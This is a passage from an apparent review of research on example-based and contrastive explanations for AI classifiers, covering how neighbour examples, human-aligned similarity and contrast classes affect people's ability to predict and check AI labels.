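This could account for part of the improvement in prediction. The drop from 98% to 93.4% means people misjudged about 0.9 more photographs per block. If the classifier had misjudged the same photographs, people could have predicted its labels correctly just by making the same mistakes, which would explain up to 0.9 points of the 1.5-point advantage. Counting only the mistakes that people expected, where $\check{y} \neq u$, would measure how much better they became at foreseeing mistakes.

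People who saw neighbours made better predictions than people who didn't, but were slightly less confident in them (4.75 against 4.89 out of 7). A survey of how well people felt they could predict the classifier might therefore have favoured the less helpful display.

### What a mixed neighbourhood reveals

People predicted better when more of the neighbours matched the answer that the classifier was about to give, and worse when fewer did. This suggests that they treated the neighbours somewhat like votes. The share of votes for class $y$ among the $k$ nearest neighbours is

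$$v_y(x) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big|\{x_i \in \mathrm{NN}_k(x, D) : y_i = y\}\big|$$

where $y_i$ is the label of neighbour $x_i$. If all four neighbours of a soccer photograph show baseball, the classifier probably sees it as baseball too, and a person who recognises soccer can expect a mistake. If two show baseball and two show other sports, the photograph is likely to be near the border, and the classifier could go either way.

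Showing examples only from the predicted class hides this information, because that class's share is always 100%. People can still learn something from how well the pictures match the case.

The comparative displays used for birds also leave out some information about the case's neighbours. They show one picture from each of the five most probable species, so users can see which species compete but not how many examples of each are near the case in the network's representation. An interface could show these counts separately. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, by Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an interface for electrocardiograms that shows both individual neighbours and aggregate information about them.

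Glasgow and colleagues chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. Ordinary photographs would presumably have fewer such neighbours, and most sets of neighbours would only confirm what people already expected.

### Examples that the AI got wrong

The examples in Chen and colleagues' study could expose the AI's mistakes directly, because each came with both the AI's prediction and the true answer. Half of the 26 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's prediction and an explanation. The prediction was right for 10 of the cases. For eight cases, the explanation showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar training cases, whatever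 their class.

Participants were right 71% of the time on both tasks when they had examples, compared with 61% and 64% when they had feature explanations and 60–61% when they had no help. The AI was right 62.5% of the time.

The results depended heavily on whether the AI was right about the two examples. The table combines the counts that Chen and colleagues published for the two tasks.

| AI's record on the two examples | Participant right when the AI was wrong | Participant right when the AI was right |
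|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9 of 33 (27%) | 87 of 93 (94%) |
| One right, one wrong | 5 of 22 (23%) | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 (87%) | no cases |

Two wrong examples were a reliable warning, because they appeared only when the AI was also wrong about the new case. Participants had judged 8 of those 23 cases wrongly on their own, and with the examples they got 7 of the 8 right. One wrong example was not a useful warning, because it appeared in about 28% of cases whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right, participants still did worse with one wrong example than with none, perhaps because it led some of them to doubt a correct answer.

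When the AI was wrong but had been right about both examples, the examples seem to have made its answer more persuasive. Participants judged 13 of those 33 cases correctly alone but only 9 with the AI's help. Across all 78 cases the AI got wrong, they were right 38 times alone and 34 times with examples. With feature explanations, correct judgments fell from 31 to 16. Examples therefore prevented most of the harm a wrong prediction can do, but did not make participants more accurate than they were alone. The gain in overall accuracy came from cases where the AI was right.

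Chen and colleagues point out that these counts can't prove that the wrong examples caused people to override the AI, but participants' comments support the idea. The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and most of those who had been right on their own were eager to discredit the AI after noticing that it had misjudged both examples. Thinking aloud may have made participants examine the examples more carefully than ordinary users would, and nearly three quarters of them were experts in machine learning or often used it.

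An example with two different labels can serve as a comparative example. In one case, the AI predicted that the author of a biography was a teacher. The two similar biographies shown as examples belonged to professors. A participant noticed that all three mentioned "sophisticated" art venues and overrode the AI. The participant learned that the case resembled biographies from another class and that the AI had trouble with such cases.

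Contrasting examples may be less useful when they don't include the AI's mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Yin that always showed two examples the AI had classified correctly, one it had put in the same class as the case and one it had put in a different class. Wang and Yin found no evidence that these examples improved decisions more than feature explanations did. Chen and colleagues suspect that people had no easily recognised sign that the prediction was unreliable, and that the examples were not always very similar to the case.

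Participants' preferences again poorly predicted which explanations they performed better with. Eleven preferred feature explanations, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred feature explanations, seven had performed better with examples.

### What a direct test would need

In a direct test, one group would see normative examples and another would see comparative examples for the same errors by the same AI, while a third would see no examples. All three groups would then predict the AI's labels for new cases. Each display should contain the same number of pictures, so that a difference between the first two groups couldn't come from one group seeing more.

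The test would need two stages, because examples from the predicted class reveal the AI's label. Anyone who sees five Caspian Terns beside a photograph knows that the AI labelled it a Caspian Tern. People could study the AI's labels with examples in the first stage, then predict its labels for new pictures without examples in the second. Glasgow and colleagues could leave the neighbours on the screen only because they came from both classes.

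The scoring should separate the AI's mistakes from its successes. Let $h$ be the share of its mistakes that a person expects and $f$ the share of its right answers that the person wrongly expects to be mistakes. Sensitivity to failure is then

$$d'_{\text{fail}} = z(h) - z(f)$$

In a test like the baseball one, a person who never expects a mistake would predict 70% of labels correctly but foresee none of the mistakes. The researchers would also need each person's own answer for every picture, to check whether people who predicted a wrong label knew it was wrong.

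It isn't clear which display would help people more. To learn that the network classifies short-tailed 6s as 0s, a person may need to see both the 0s they resemble and the 6s that the network classifies correctly. A fourth group could see some of each.

Recent studies have used parts of this design. Nguyen and colleagues compared a single-class display with a mixed one but didn't ask people to predict the AI's labels, and neither did Ford and Keane in 2025. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) had people learn to predict an AI's labels for plots of values over time, but the explanations it tested were heatmaps. *Rules or Weights?* also used prediction tasks, but it tested rules and numerical weights.

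## How should the contrasting examples be chosen?

To show contrasting examples, a designer has to choose a measure of similarity and a competing class. The measure should match what people see, because examples that are close only in a network's representation can confuse people more than random ones do. The AI's second choice is a good competing class for people who are checking for mistakes, while the answer the user would probably have given seems better for teaching.

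### Training a network on what looks alike

Liu and colleagues trained one network both to classify pictures and to place pictures close together if people find them similar. To learn what people find similar, they collected triplet judgements, in which a person sees a reference picture above two others and chooses which of the two looks more like it. Eighty online workers made 50 judgements each about butterflies and moths, and 100 others made 20 each about chest X-rays, which are harder to compare. Each set of judgements cost about $80 or less.

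Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lambda\Big[-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p(y\mid x)\Big] + (1-\lambda)\Big[\sum_{(r,a,b)\in T}\max\big(d(r,a)-d(r,b)+1,\;0\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the labelled training set and $T$ is the set of triplets. In each triplet, $r$ is the reference picture, $a$ is the picture that people judged closer to $r$, and $b$ is the other picture.

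The left-hand term penalises poor classification. If the network gives the correct label $y$ a probability of 90%, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gives 10%, about 2.3. The right-hand term penalises disagreement with people about similarity. It is zero when $b$ is at least one unit farther from the reference than $a$ is. If $a$ is 3 units away and $b$ is 3.4, the penalty is 0.6. If $b$ is only 2 units away, the network has the order backwards and the penalty is 2.

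The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between learning to classify examples and learning which ones look alike. At 1 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at 0 it doesn't learn to classify at all. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

The two terms sometimes conflict, because people may judge a butterfly to be more similar to a moth than to another butterfly. About 16% of the judgements in the butterfly task conflicted in this way, and the researchers left them out when training the network they tested on people.

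A designer could get human-like similarity more simply by training a separate network just to find look-alikes. Liu and colleagues warn against this because the examples would come from a representation that played no part in the AI's answer. They regard such examples as persuasion rather than justification.

### Aligned, unaligned and random examples

To test the examples, Liu and colleagues gave laypeople a new picture with one labelled example from each class and asked them to name its class. With the neutral policy, both examples were the nearest in their class. With the persuasive policy, people saw the nearest example from the predicted class and the farthest from the other class. If $y'$ is the other class and $\mathrm{FN}_1$ picks the farthest picture, the persuasive pair is

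$$E_{\text{pers}}(x) = \{\mathrm{NN}_1(x, D_{\hat{y}}),\ \mathrm{FN}_1(x, D_{y'})\}$$

Another group saw a random example from each class. The researchers did not test random examples with the justification policy, which shows only the predicted class.

| Examples shown | Correct on butterflies and moths | Correct on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, by the classifier's similarity | 60.5% | 63.8% |
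| Nearest from each class, by human-aligned similarity | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive pair, by the classifier's similarity | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive pair, by human-aligned similarity | 97.8% | 90.0% |

Aligning the network with human judgements raised accuracy by 35 points for butterflies and moths and by 15 points for X-rays. The examples that the original classifier measured as nearest were worse than random examples in the butterfly task and no better in the X-ray task. One possible reason is that the moth this classifier places nearest to a butterfly is the most butterfly-like moth in the collection, while the nearest butterfly may not look much like the butterfly being classified.

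It isn't clear which of the two pictures produced the gain. In a separate test, 30 people saw the two networks' choices from the predicted class and picked the one that looked more like the case. They preferred the human-aligned choice only 53% of the time, which can hardly explain a 35-point rise. The picture from the other class probably mattered more, but Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to compare those. They did run a simulation that used a network trained only on triplets in place of a person. By that network's measure, the aligned network's picture from the other class was closer to the case than its rival's 97.5% of the time. A closer contrast should have made the task harder, so the gain is still unexplained.

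Another simulation suggests that the network has to learn from human perception and not just from more labels. It used pictures of two fictional insect species that differ in head and body size, and a simulated person who judged similarity by a fixed formula. The simulated person got 89.7% right with an ordinary classifier's neighbours, and 94.9% after the network was trained on that person's triplet judgements. Using only triplets that compared insects of the same species, which reveal nothing about the labels, raised the score to 96.0%. When the researchers instead generated triplets from the labels, treating any two insects of the same species as more alike than insects of different species, the score fell to 72.3%.

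Aligned similarity helps only if the features people notice are relevant to the class. When the simulated person looked only at tail length and texture, which are irrelevant to the species, alignment made almost no difference (75.9% against 75.3%). This matters for medical images, because laypeople's judgements may rest on superficial features. Liu and colleagues expect experts' judgements to yield better representations, but they didn't test any experts.

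Even when similarity is measured well, the nearest example isn't always the most useful. Liu and colleagues point out that when a case lies close to the border between two classes, it and both examples may look too alike for a person to tell apart. They suggest that more distant examples might make the difference easier to see.

### Why not show the most persuasive pair?

Persuasive pairs gave the highest scores in both tasks, but Liu and colleagues advise against using them. They included these pairs only to test whether distances in their representation match people's sense of similarity. If the distances match, the nearest example should look similar and the farthest should not.

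A persuasive pair reveals the AI's answer indirectly. One example resembles the case and the other plainly doesn't, so people choose the label of the similar one. For butterflies and moths, people scored 97.8%, almost the same as the network's 97.5%. If the network mistook a butterfly for a moth, the pair would be the moth most similar to that butterfly and the butterfly least similar to it, and people would probably repeat the mistake.

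Such a score requires little understanding. The simulated person who noticed only tail length and texture got about 76% right with the nearest example from each species, but 100% with persuasive pairs, because the network was always right and the pair always pointed to its answer.

Liu and colleagues also object that choosing distant examples to steer people towards an answer takes the decision away from them. The farthest example may be an outlier, which would give people a distorted idea of the other class.

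The experiments did not measure how much persuasive pairs increase over-reliance, and the danger is inferred from how the policy works. Participants never saw an AI label to accept or reject, and the butterfly test had only 40 pictures, so a network with 97.5% accuracy got just one wrong.

Persuasive pairs also show that comparative examples don't always raise doubt. One example in each pair comes from a competing class, but it is chosen because it is easy to dismiss. In the tern case, a picture of a hummingbird would contrast with the wrong label, "Caspian Tern", but would only make that label look better.

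### The AI's runner-up

The most obvious source of a serious contrast is the class that the AI ranks second. If the AI is wrong, this class has a good chance of being right. How good follows from the accuracy figures that Nguyen and colleagues published for three classifiers, of 200 bird species, 196 models of car and 120 breeds of dog. If $A_K$ is the share of pictures whose true class is among the $K$ most probable, then the share of the AI's mistakes for which a display of $K$ classes includes the right answer is

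$$\frac{A_K - A_1}{1 - A_1}$$

| Classes shown, including the predicted one | Birds | Cars | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 63% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 82% | 88% | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 96% |

Showing only the runner-up would therefore include the correct species for about half of the bird classifier's mistakes. Each additional class adds the correct species for fewer mistakes than the one before, and gives people more pictures to compare.

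Showing a fixed number of classes wastes space when the AI has only one serious alternative. For the Pine Warbler that the classifier nearly got right, the third, fourth and fifth species all had probabilities that rounded to 0%. Pictures of such species may be too easy to dismiss, like the farthest example in a persuasive pair.

Nguyen and colleagues tried limiting their automatic procedure for correcting the classifier to classes with a probability of at least 1%. This reduced the average number of classes from 10 to about 2.5 per photograph, and accuracy fell only from 88.59% to 88.51%. They didn't test this rule with people. A display that used it could often drop two or three species and show more pictures of the remaining ones.

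The order of the classes also depends on how the system measures similarity. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether two pictures show the same bird species. When they used it to rank the species the classifier rated most probable, the right species came first for 87.72% of photographs, compared with 60.20% when they used the classifier's own similarity measure. Training the second network on look-alikes helped. They paired each training photograph with the nearest pictures from the wrong species that the classifier rated most probable. Pairs with randomly chosen wrong species were usually too easy to teach the network much about subtle differences.

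This second network learned from labels, as did the network that did so badly for Liu and colleagues' simulated person. It may still rank species well, because the ranking depends on which species is correct rather than on how similar the pictures look. But a system could reasonably use one measure to choose which species to show and a human-aligned one to choose the picture of each.

### The answer the user has in mind

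Users may have a different alternative in mind from the AI's second choice. A beginner who reads "Caspian Tern" may want to know why the bird isn't a gull, even if the AI gives gulls almost no chance. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) make this objection to systems that take the contrast from the model's closest class in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They argue that people who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this and not the answer I expected?", so the system should predict what people expect.

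They tested the idea with written explanations in a task where people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One such person was Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, but many people would choose resistance training. An ordinary explanation lists every reason for pilates, including that it is low intensity and often done indoors in groups. The contrastive explanation is that although resistance training may build more muscle, pilates does more for flexibility.

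To produce such an explanation, the system scores each exercise $y$ for a person $x$ on intensity, goals and preferences. Call the list of scores $g(x, y)$. A set of weights $w_E$, learned from an expert's rankings, says how much each score should count. Another set, $w_H$, learned from laypeople's unaided choices, says how much each one counts for them. If the AI suggests $\hat{y}$, the predicted human answer is the best remaining exercise by the laypeople's weights:

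$$q = \arg\max_{y \neq \hat{y}} \; w_H \cdot g(x, y)$$

The system then compares the two exercises by the expert's weights. For each aspect $j$, it computes

$$\Delta_j = w_{E,j}\,\big(g_j(x,\hat{y}) - g_j(x,q)\big)$$

A positive $\Delta_j$ means the AI's choice is better in that aspect, and a negative one means the human choice is better. The explanation leaves out every aspect where $\Delta_j$ is zero. A language model turns the remaining differences into sentences.

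Buçinca and colleagues analysed results from 628 people. Each person first judged five cases alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone to measure what they had learned. The simulated AI was right on 10 of the 14 middle cases.

| Help during the 14 cases | Correct afterwards, without AI | Correct during the 14 cases | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 31% | – |
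| AI's choice with reasons for it | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| AI's choice contrasted with a random exercise | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| AI's choice contrasted with the predicted human answer | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| AI's choice contrasted with the person's own first answer | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who saw the AI's choice contrasted with a predicted human answer later scored 8 points higher than people who saw only reasons for the AI's choice. This difference is about a third of a standard deviation and unlikely to be due to chance. People who saw a random exercise as the contrast scored only 2 points higher than those given one-sided explanations, although the format was the same and the explanation introduced the random exercise as what "many people" would choose. This suggests that which competitor is shown matters more than whether one is shown, although the 6-point gap between the predicted and random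 contrasts could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$).

People may learn more when the contrasting example is the answer a person is predicted to give, because that is the mistake they are most likely to make again. Someone who would have chosen resistance training learns why that is wrong. Few people would have chosen boxing, so an argument against it corrects few mistakes.

If people give their own answer first, the system can use it as the contrast instead of predicting one. This approach did not produce significantly more learning than one-sided explanations, and people disliked it. They felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the predicted contrast before deciding. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an AI that criticises every decision may seem like a micromanager.

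The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable than the comparisons between kinds of help. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but only from the AI groups. This may have raised the scores of all the AI groups. The tests also came immediately after the practice, so they don't show whether the skill lasted.

The contrast also did not improve decisions while the AI was available. All four groups with AI help scored 54–58%, well below the 71% they would have scored by always following the AI. A contrast with gulls might therefore help someone who wants to learn about birds, but someone who needs to know whether a particular bird is a Caspian Tern has little reason to prefer it to a contrast with the AI's second choice.

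Using this method with pictures would require data on which classes people confuse. A single model of the average person may also be too crude, because unaided choices varied a lot between people in the exercise task. Buçinca and colleagues expect contrasts based on each person's own habits to work better. With pictures, people also have to find the relevant difference themselves.

### Different examples for different purposes

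Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, choose examples according to whether the user wants to understand a correct prediction, investigate a wrong one or clarify an ambiguous one. Their method starts from each training example's influence on the prediction, meaning how much the prediction would change if the model had never seen that example. If $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives a label less probability, the influence of example $z$ is

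$$I(z) = \ell(\text{trained without } z) - \ell(\text{trained with } z)$$

A positive value means the example supports the label, because removing it would make the label less probable. The method estimates this effect, since retraining the model once per example would take far too long.

Examples can support or oppose a prediction whichever class they come from, which gives four groups.

| | Same class as the prediction | Other class |
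|---|---|---|
| Supports the prediction | Support | Support by contrast |
| Opposes the prediction | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

Users see the two supporting groups when the prediction is correct. When it is ambiguous, they see "support" and "oppose", which contain examples favoring each label, and when it is wrong, they see all four groups. Within each group, the method prioritizes examples that have a large influence, resemble the case and differ from each other.

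In one case, a model labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. The dog pictures that supported this label and the fish pictures that opposed it all had people in them, but the fish pictures that supported it by contrast did not. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the model was treating people as a sign of dogs, and they found other photographs of fish with people that it had also labelled as dogs. Five similar dog pictures might have suggested the same explanation, but the fish pictures made it possible to check that explanation.

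A user couldn't have known from the photograph alone which of these displays to ask for. A developer with the correct labels knows that the prediction is wrong and can look for the cause. A birdwatcher doesn't know, and if the system chooses examples as though the prediction were correct, it will leave out all the opposing ones. The birdwatcher would then be reassured both by Caspian Terns that support the label and by other birds that support it by contrast. Selection by purpose therefore suits people who debug models better than people who have to decide whether to trust a label.

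The method also leaves open which competing class to use, because Nematov and colleagues tested it only on tasks with two classes. For tasks with more classes, they suggest either treating all the other classes as one group or comparing the predicted class with each of them separately. With 200 bird species, a designer using the second option would still have to choose among 199 competing classes.

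There is little evidence from users. Nematov and colleagues showed the examples to 33 volunteers, explained what each group of examples meant and asked for their opinions. All 33 agreed that contrast had helped them understand the predictions. But when the prediction was correct, 93–100% of people, depending on their expertise, found the same-class supporting examples useful, compared with 67–75% for the contrasting ones. The study did not compare the examples with another method or test what people had understood.

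### When the right answer is missing

If all the classes shown are wrong, the predicted one may still match the input best, and a user who compares the pictures carefully will then accept the wrong label with more confidence than before.

This happened by design in the exercise experiment. When the simulated AI was wrong, it suggested people's most likely mistake, and the explanation contrasted this with their second most likely mistake. People who saw both wrong answers followed the AI 58% of the time, as often as people who saw only one. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people picked the better of two bad options. They leave open whether a contrast with a better answer than the AI's would reduce over-reliance.

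In the bird experiment, the right species was on the screen for most of the wrong labels that people accepted. The right species is absent from the classifier's top five for about 18% of its mistakes, but people who saw five species accepted 51% of the wrong labels. Even if they accepted every wrong label when the right species was missing, they must also have accepted about 40% of the wrong labels when it was shown. These figures are approximate because the five species in the experiment came from the reordered list, but they suggest that choosing better pictures of the right species could prevent more mistakes than adding a sixth or seventh species.

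The risk varies from case to case, and the AI's probabilities give some indication of it. The share of probability that a display of $K$ classes leaves out is

$$1 - \sum_{c \in T_K(x)} p(c \mid x)$$

For the misread tern, the five species on the screen account for 99% of the probability. For a photograph of a Suzuki Aerio, another of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the car classifier gave its five most probable models 20%, 16%, 6%, 6% and 3%. Those figures add up to 51%, which leaves an estimated 49% chance that the right model wasn't among the five.

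An interface could keep adding classes until they covered, say, 95% of the probability, and offer "none of these" as an answer. That 95% would be too optimistic for a classifier that is often confident when wrong, as Xu and colleagues found with a different AI. For the Suzuki, reaching 95% would take at least 15 more car models, since each remaining model has a probability of at most 3%. Few people could compare that many cars, so the interface might do better to tell them that the AI can't identify the car.

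## Do the effects hold for other tasks and other users?

Most of the evidence comes from laypeople judging pictures. Bird experts, loan applicants and house valuers differ from them in what they already know, what they can take in at a glance and what they want from an explanation. Researchers have studied people in roles like these, but hardly any have varied whether the examples came from one class or several. Their studies mostly suggest reasons why the effects might change, and less often show that they do.

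### Expert bird watchers

*User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*, by Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani, reports two studies with expert bird watchers recruited from mailing lists for rare sightings in Southern California. The participants saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photograph that count towards an AI's answer. They saw no example pictures, so "contrasting" has a different meaning here.

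The standard heatmaps came from LIME, a method that alters an image and observes how the AI's answer changes. To make a contrasting heatmap, the researchers took the heatmap for the bird's species, $X$, and subtracted the heatmap for a similar species, $Y$:

$$H_{\text{contrast}}(i) = H_X(i) - H_Y(i)$$

Here $H_X(i)$ is the strength of the evidence for species $X$ at pixel $i$. Areas with equal evidence for both species cancel out, which leaves those with more evidence for $X$ than for $Y$. The researchers also averaged heatmaps from 11 separately trained networks, because a single network may rely on only one of several useful features.

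One study compared standard heatmaps with averaged ones, and the other compared standard heatmaps with contrasting ones. Participants saw 24 photographs twice, once with each kind of heatmap. The photographs showed ten species in five easily confused pairs, such as two ducks, the common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye. Participants named the species and rated the highlighting from 1 to 7.

| | Standard | Averaged (26 people) | Standard | Contrasting (19 people) |
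|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the important areas (median) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Would recommend it (median) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Species named correctly | 90.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 86.0% |

The experts significantly preferred both new kinds of heatmap, but neither significantly improved their identifications. The second study had only 456 answers for each kind of heatmap, so it could easily have missed a true gain of four or five points. Participants may also have remembered a photograph the second time they saw it and repeated their answer.

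Averaging raised the ratings more than contrast did, although the two sets of ratings came from different people. The experts therefore seem to have wanted better highlighting in general rather than contrast in particular. The studies also provide no evidence about whether users accept wrong labels, because participants named the birds themselves and the classifier made mistakes on less than 2% of photographs.

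Comparative examples might help experts in a way that contrasting heatmaps can't. Soltani and colleagues point out that an experienced bird watcher may know that a white patch on the face distinguishes the two goldeneye species, but forget which has the round patch and which has the crescent. A heatmap shows only where to look, but a labelled picture of each duck would also show which patch it has.

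### What experts already know

Familiarity with a subject affects how many of an AI's mistakes people catch. In Ford and Keane's study, English speakers who were shown nearest neighbours spotted far more errors on ordinary digits than on Kannada digits. When the AI was right, they also rated these examples as more helpful for ordinary digits (4.77 out of 5) than for Kannada digits (4.37), although they needed less help with ordinary digits.

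*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern with written answers from language models. People who already knew the answer to a question judged the AI's solution most accurately when it came without an explanation. People who were unsure whether they could solve the problem seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation.

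Experts can also be too sceptical. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people made tutoring decisions with advice from GPT-4, a language model, and the tutors often overrode correct advice. The tutors were also much younger than the other participants (22 on average, against 39), so expertise may not explain the whole difference between the groups. If contrasting examples raise doubt in experts as they do in laypeople, they could make experts override correct advice even more often.

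An expert who reads "Caspian Tern" will probably think of the Elegant Tern without help, so a picture of one would add less than it does for a layperson who has never heard of the species. This is a reasonable prediction, but none of these studies tested it.

### When the example is another person

When an AI system makes a decision about a person, a contrasting example describes someone else. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 698 people, who each read one of six scenarios and then ranked six written explanations of the AI's decision. The scenarios were a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, a good or bad medical result, and a good or bad film recommendation.

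| Explanation | Compares the user with | Causes it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | Nobody | All |
| Thorough same-outcome case | Another person with the same outcome | All |
| Brief same-outcome case | Another person with the same outcome | Only the main ones |
| Opposite-outcome case | Another person with the opposite outcome | Only the main ones |
| Earlier self | The user's own past, when the outcome was the opposite | Only the main ones |
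| Hypothetical self | The user in different circumstances | Only the main ones |

Overall, the full list ranked highest on every measure, including how understandable, useful and trustworthy it seemed. The brief same-outcome case ranked lowest on all of them.

The success of the full list isn't good evidence against contrast, because none of the explanations that used an opposite outcome gave all the causes. The fairest comparison is between the opposite-outcome case and the brief same-outcome case, since both refer to another person and give only the main causes. The opposite-outcome case ranked higher on every measure. It also ranked above the thorough same-outcome case on trust and usefulness, despite giving less detail.

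The rankings depended on the scenario. For the refused loan, people liked the opposite-outcome case and the hypothetical self best. For the bad medical result, the opposite-outcome case did about as well as the full list. For the late arrival, a comparison with the user's usual journey did about as well as the full list.

Participants rated all three of these situations as more serious and urgent than film recommendations. But they also involve bad news, and somebody refused a loan may just want to know what to change. Because the study used only one scenario of each sort, it can't separate the effect of high stakes from the effects of bad news or the subject matter.

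Some participants objected to comparison itself. Among the 77 who commented on it, 14 disliked comparisons with other people, another 14 disliked comparisons with people similar to themselves, and 13 wanted no comparisons at all. But 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people, and 6 liked comparisons with people who had the opposite outcome. Users are unlikely to object when an app compares pictures of birds.

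Participants only ranked the texts and didn't decide whether to accept the AI's answer. The researchers assumed that the explanations were accurate, but an opposite-outcome case that makes a correct refusal easier to understand might also make a mistaken one more convincing.

### Similar cases with different labels

The interviews for *EUCA* suggest why some users might dislike a mixed display. The researchers showed 32 laypeople cards with different kinds of explanation for four tasks: pricing a house, predicting diabetes, buying a self-driving car and studying birds for an exam. Participants found similar examples easy to understand but became confused when those examples had different labels. One said that a bird card had "too many choices".

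They may have been right to be confused, because neighbours with different labels can be a sign that the AI's answer is uncertain. Glasgow and colleagues found that people predicted a classifier's answers better when they could see neighbours from either class. The cards in the interviews were mock-ups, and the researchers didn't score participants' judgements, so the complaints show that people found mixed labels unpleasant or hard to interpret, but not that mixed labels made their decisions worse.

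One participant said that a pair of contrasting birds helped with remembering their different features, but also worried that it "will make me remember the wrong thing". That worry matters less to someone who is only checking a label.

*EUCA* suggests that typical examples might reduce the confusion because typical members of different classes are easier to tell apart than near neighbours. But they could also be less relevant, because a typical Caspian Tern and a typical Elegant Tern may look clearly different while the bird in the photograph lies somewhere between them.

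Participants also had difficulty with examples made up of health records, which take time to read and compare. One didn't want to read other people's records at all. Another asked for a table with the important features highlighted.

### Loan applications in a table

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used a display like the one that participant wanted. They had 288 people accept or reject loan applications described by 11 attributes. One group saw the three most similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each. Another saw three versions of the current application, each altered so that the AI would make the opposite decision. Both displays highlighted the values that differed from the current application. Other groups saw different explanations, the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy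 but no explanation, or no AI help.

Of the recent studies, this one comes closest to comparing normative and comparative examples on a task without pictures, but the similar applications could have either prediction, and the altered ones weren't real cases.

People who saw the altered applications appeared to make more accurate decisions than people without AI help. The difference ($p = 0.0149$) wasn't statistically significant at the threshold of 0.01, which the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They didn't report a direct comparison with the group that saw similar applications.

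A follow-up analysis separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. Cau and Spano conclude that the altered applications encouraged people to follow right predictions but could also make them less accurate on those predictions. These claims can't both be true, because there were only two possible decisions and anyone who agreed with a right prediction was also right.

The published figures are consistent if the main effect is the effect for wrong predictions. In that case, the altered applications raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong and by 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. A rise of 0.87 would take someone from 50% correct to about 70%. The altered applications would then have helped people reject wrong predictions without making them reject right ones, which would be evidence of better judgement, not just more doubt.

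That evidence is weak. The analysis was exploratory, and the AI was wrong about only three of the eight loans that counted, so something peculiar to those three could have produced the result. People also rated the altered applications harder to understand than a chart of how much each attribute contributed, so again the display people found easier may not have been the more useful one.

### When the answer is a number

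A house price has no class, so "normative" and "comparative" need new definitions. One option is to define contrast by a difference in value. If $\hat{y}$ is the AI's estimate, $y_i$ is the known price of house $x_i$, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that matters to the user, a comparative example would be

$$\arg\min_{x_i \in D} d(x, x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |y_i - \hat{y}| \geq \delta$$

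For an estimate of $620,000 and a $\delta$ of $100,000, the system would look for the most similar house that sold for no more than $520,000 or at least $720,000. Normative examples would be similar houses with prices within $100,000 of the estimate.

Any choice of $\delta$ is somewhat arbitrary. A tiny $\delta$ may select just another near neighbour, while a very large one may select a house too different to teach the user anything. The contrasting price can also be higher or lower than the estimate. A seller may ask why the house isn't worth $720,000, while a buyer may ask why it isn't worth $520,000. No study appears to have tested this kind of selection on users.

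Zhang and colleagues based another approach on how property valuers use "comparables", which are similar houses with known prices. Their system explains what each difference between the houses is worth. In one example, a comparable sold for $600,000. The system subtracts $76,800 because the user's house is smaller, adds $2,800 because it is in better condition and adds $44,800 because it is closer to the city centre. The adjusted price is about $570,700. The system adjusts a second comparable from $710,000 to $662,300, and an average weighted by similarity gives an estimate of $620,200.

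The breakdown also lets users notice when the AI behaves oddly. The $44,800 is for being a twentieth of a mile closer to the centre, which seems far too much.

In an experiment with 330 people, those who saw these adjustments one step at a time estimated house prices and salaries more accurately than those who saw unadjusted comparables or either of two simpler kinds of help. The advantage didn't differ significantly between houses and salaries. People made smaller errors with two comparables than with one, but larger errors with four than with three. Their ratings of the displays' helpfulness didn't differ significantly.

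Unadjusted examples may therefore be less useful when a case is a list of numbers. A person can see that two birds have different bills, but can't see how much a bathroom adds to a price. The adjustments made the examples easier to read, but they also gave people information from the AI's model. The researchers didn't vary how close the comparables' prices were to the estimate, so the experiment doesn't show whether contrast in value helps.

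Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals. The professionals liked explanations based on comparables, which match how they already work. But one objected that the hypothetical houses between a comparable and the user's house have no market price. Professionals who have to defend a valuation may prefer a real contrasting case to an invented one.

### Text and language models

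No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared same-class with other-class examples for written cases or for a language model's answers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and some participants saw the two nearest neighbours. That experiment compared showing examples to highlighting words, but did not compare same-class with other-class examples.

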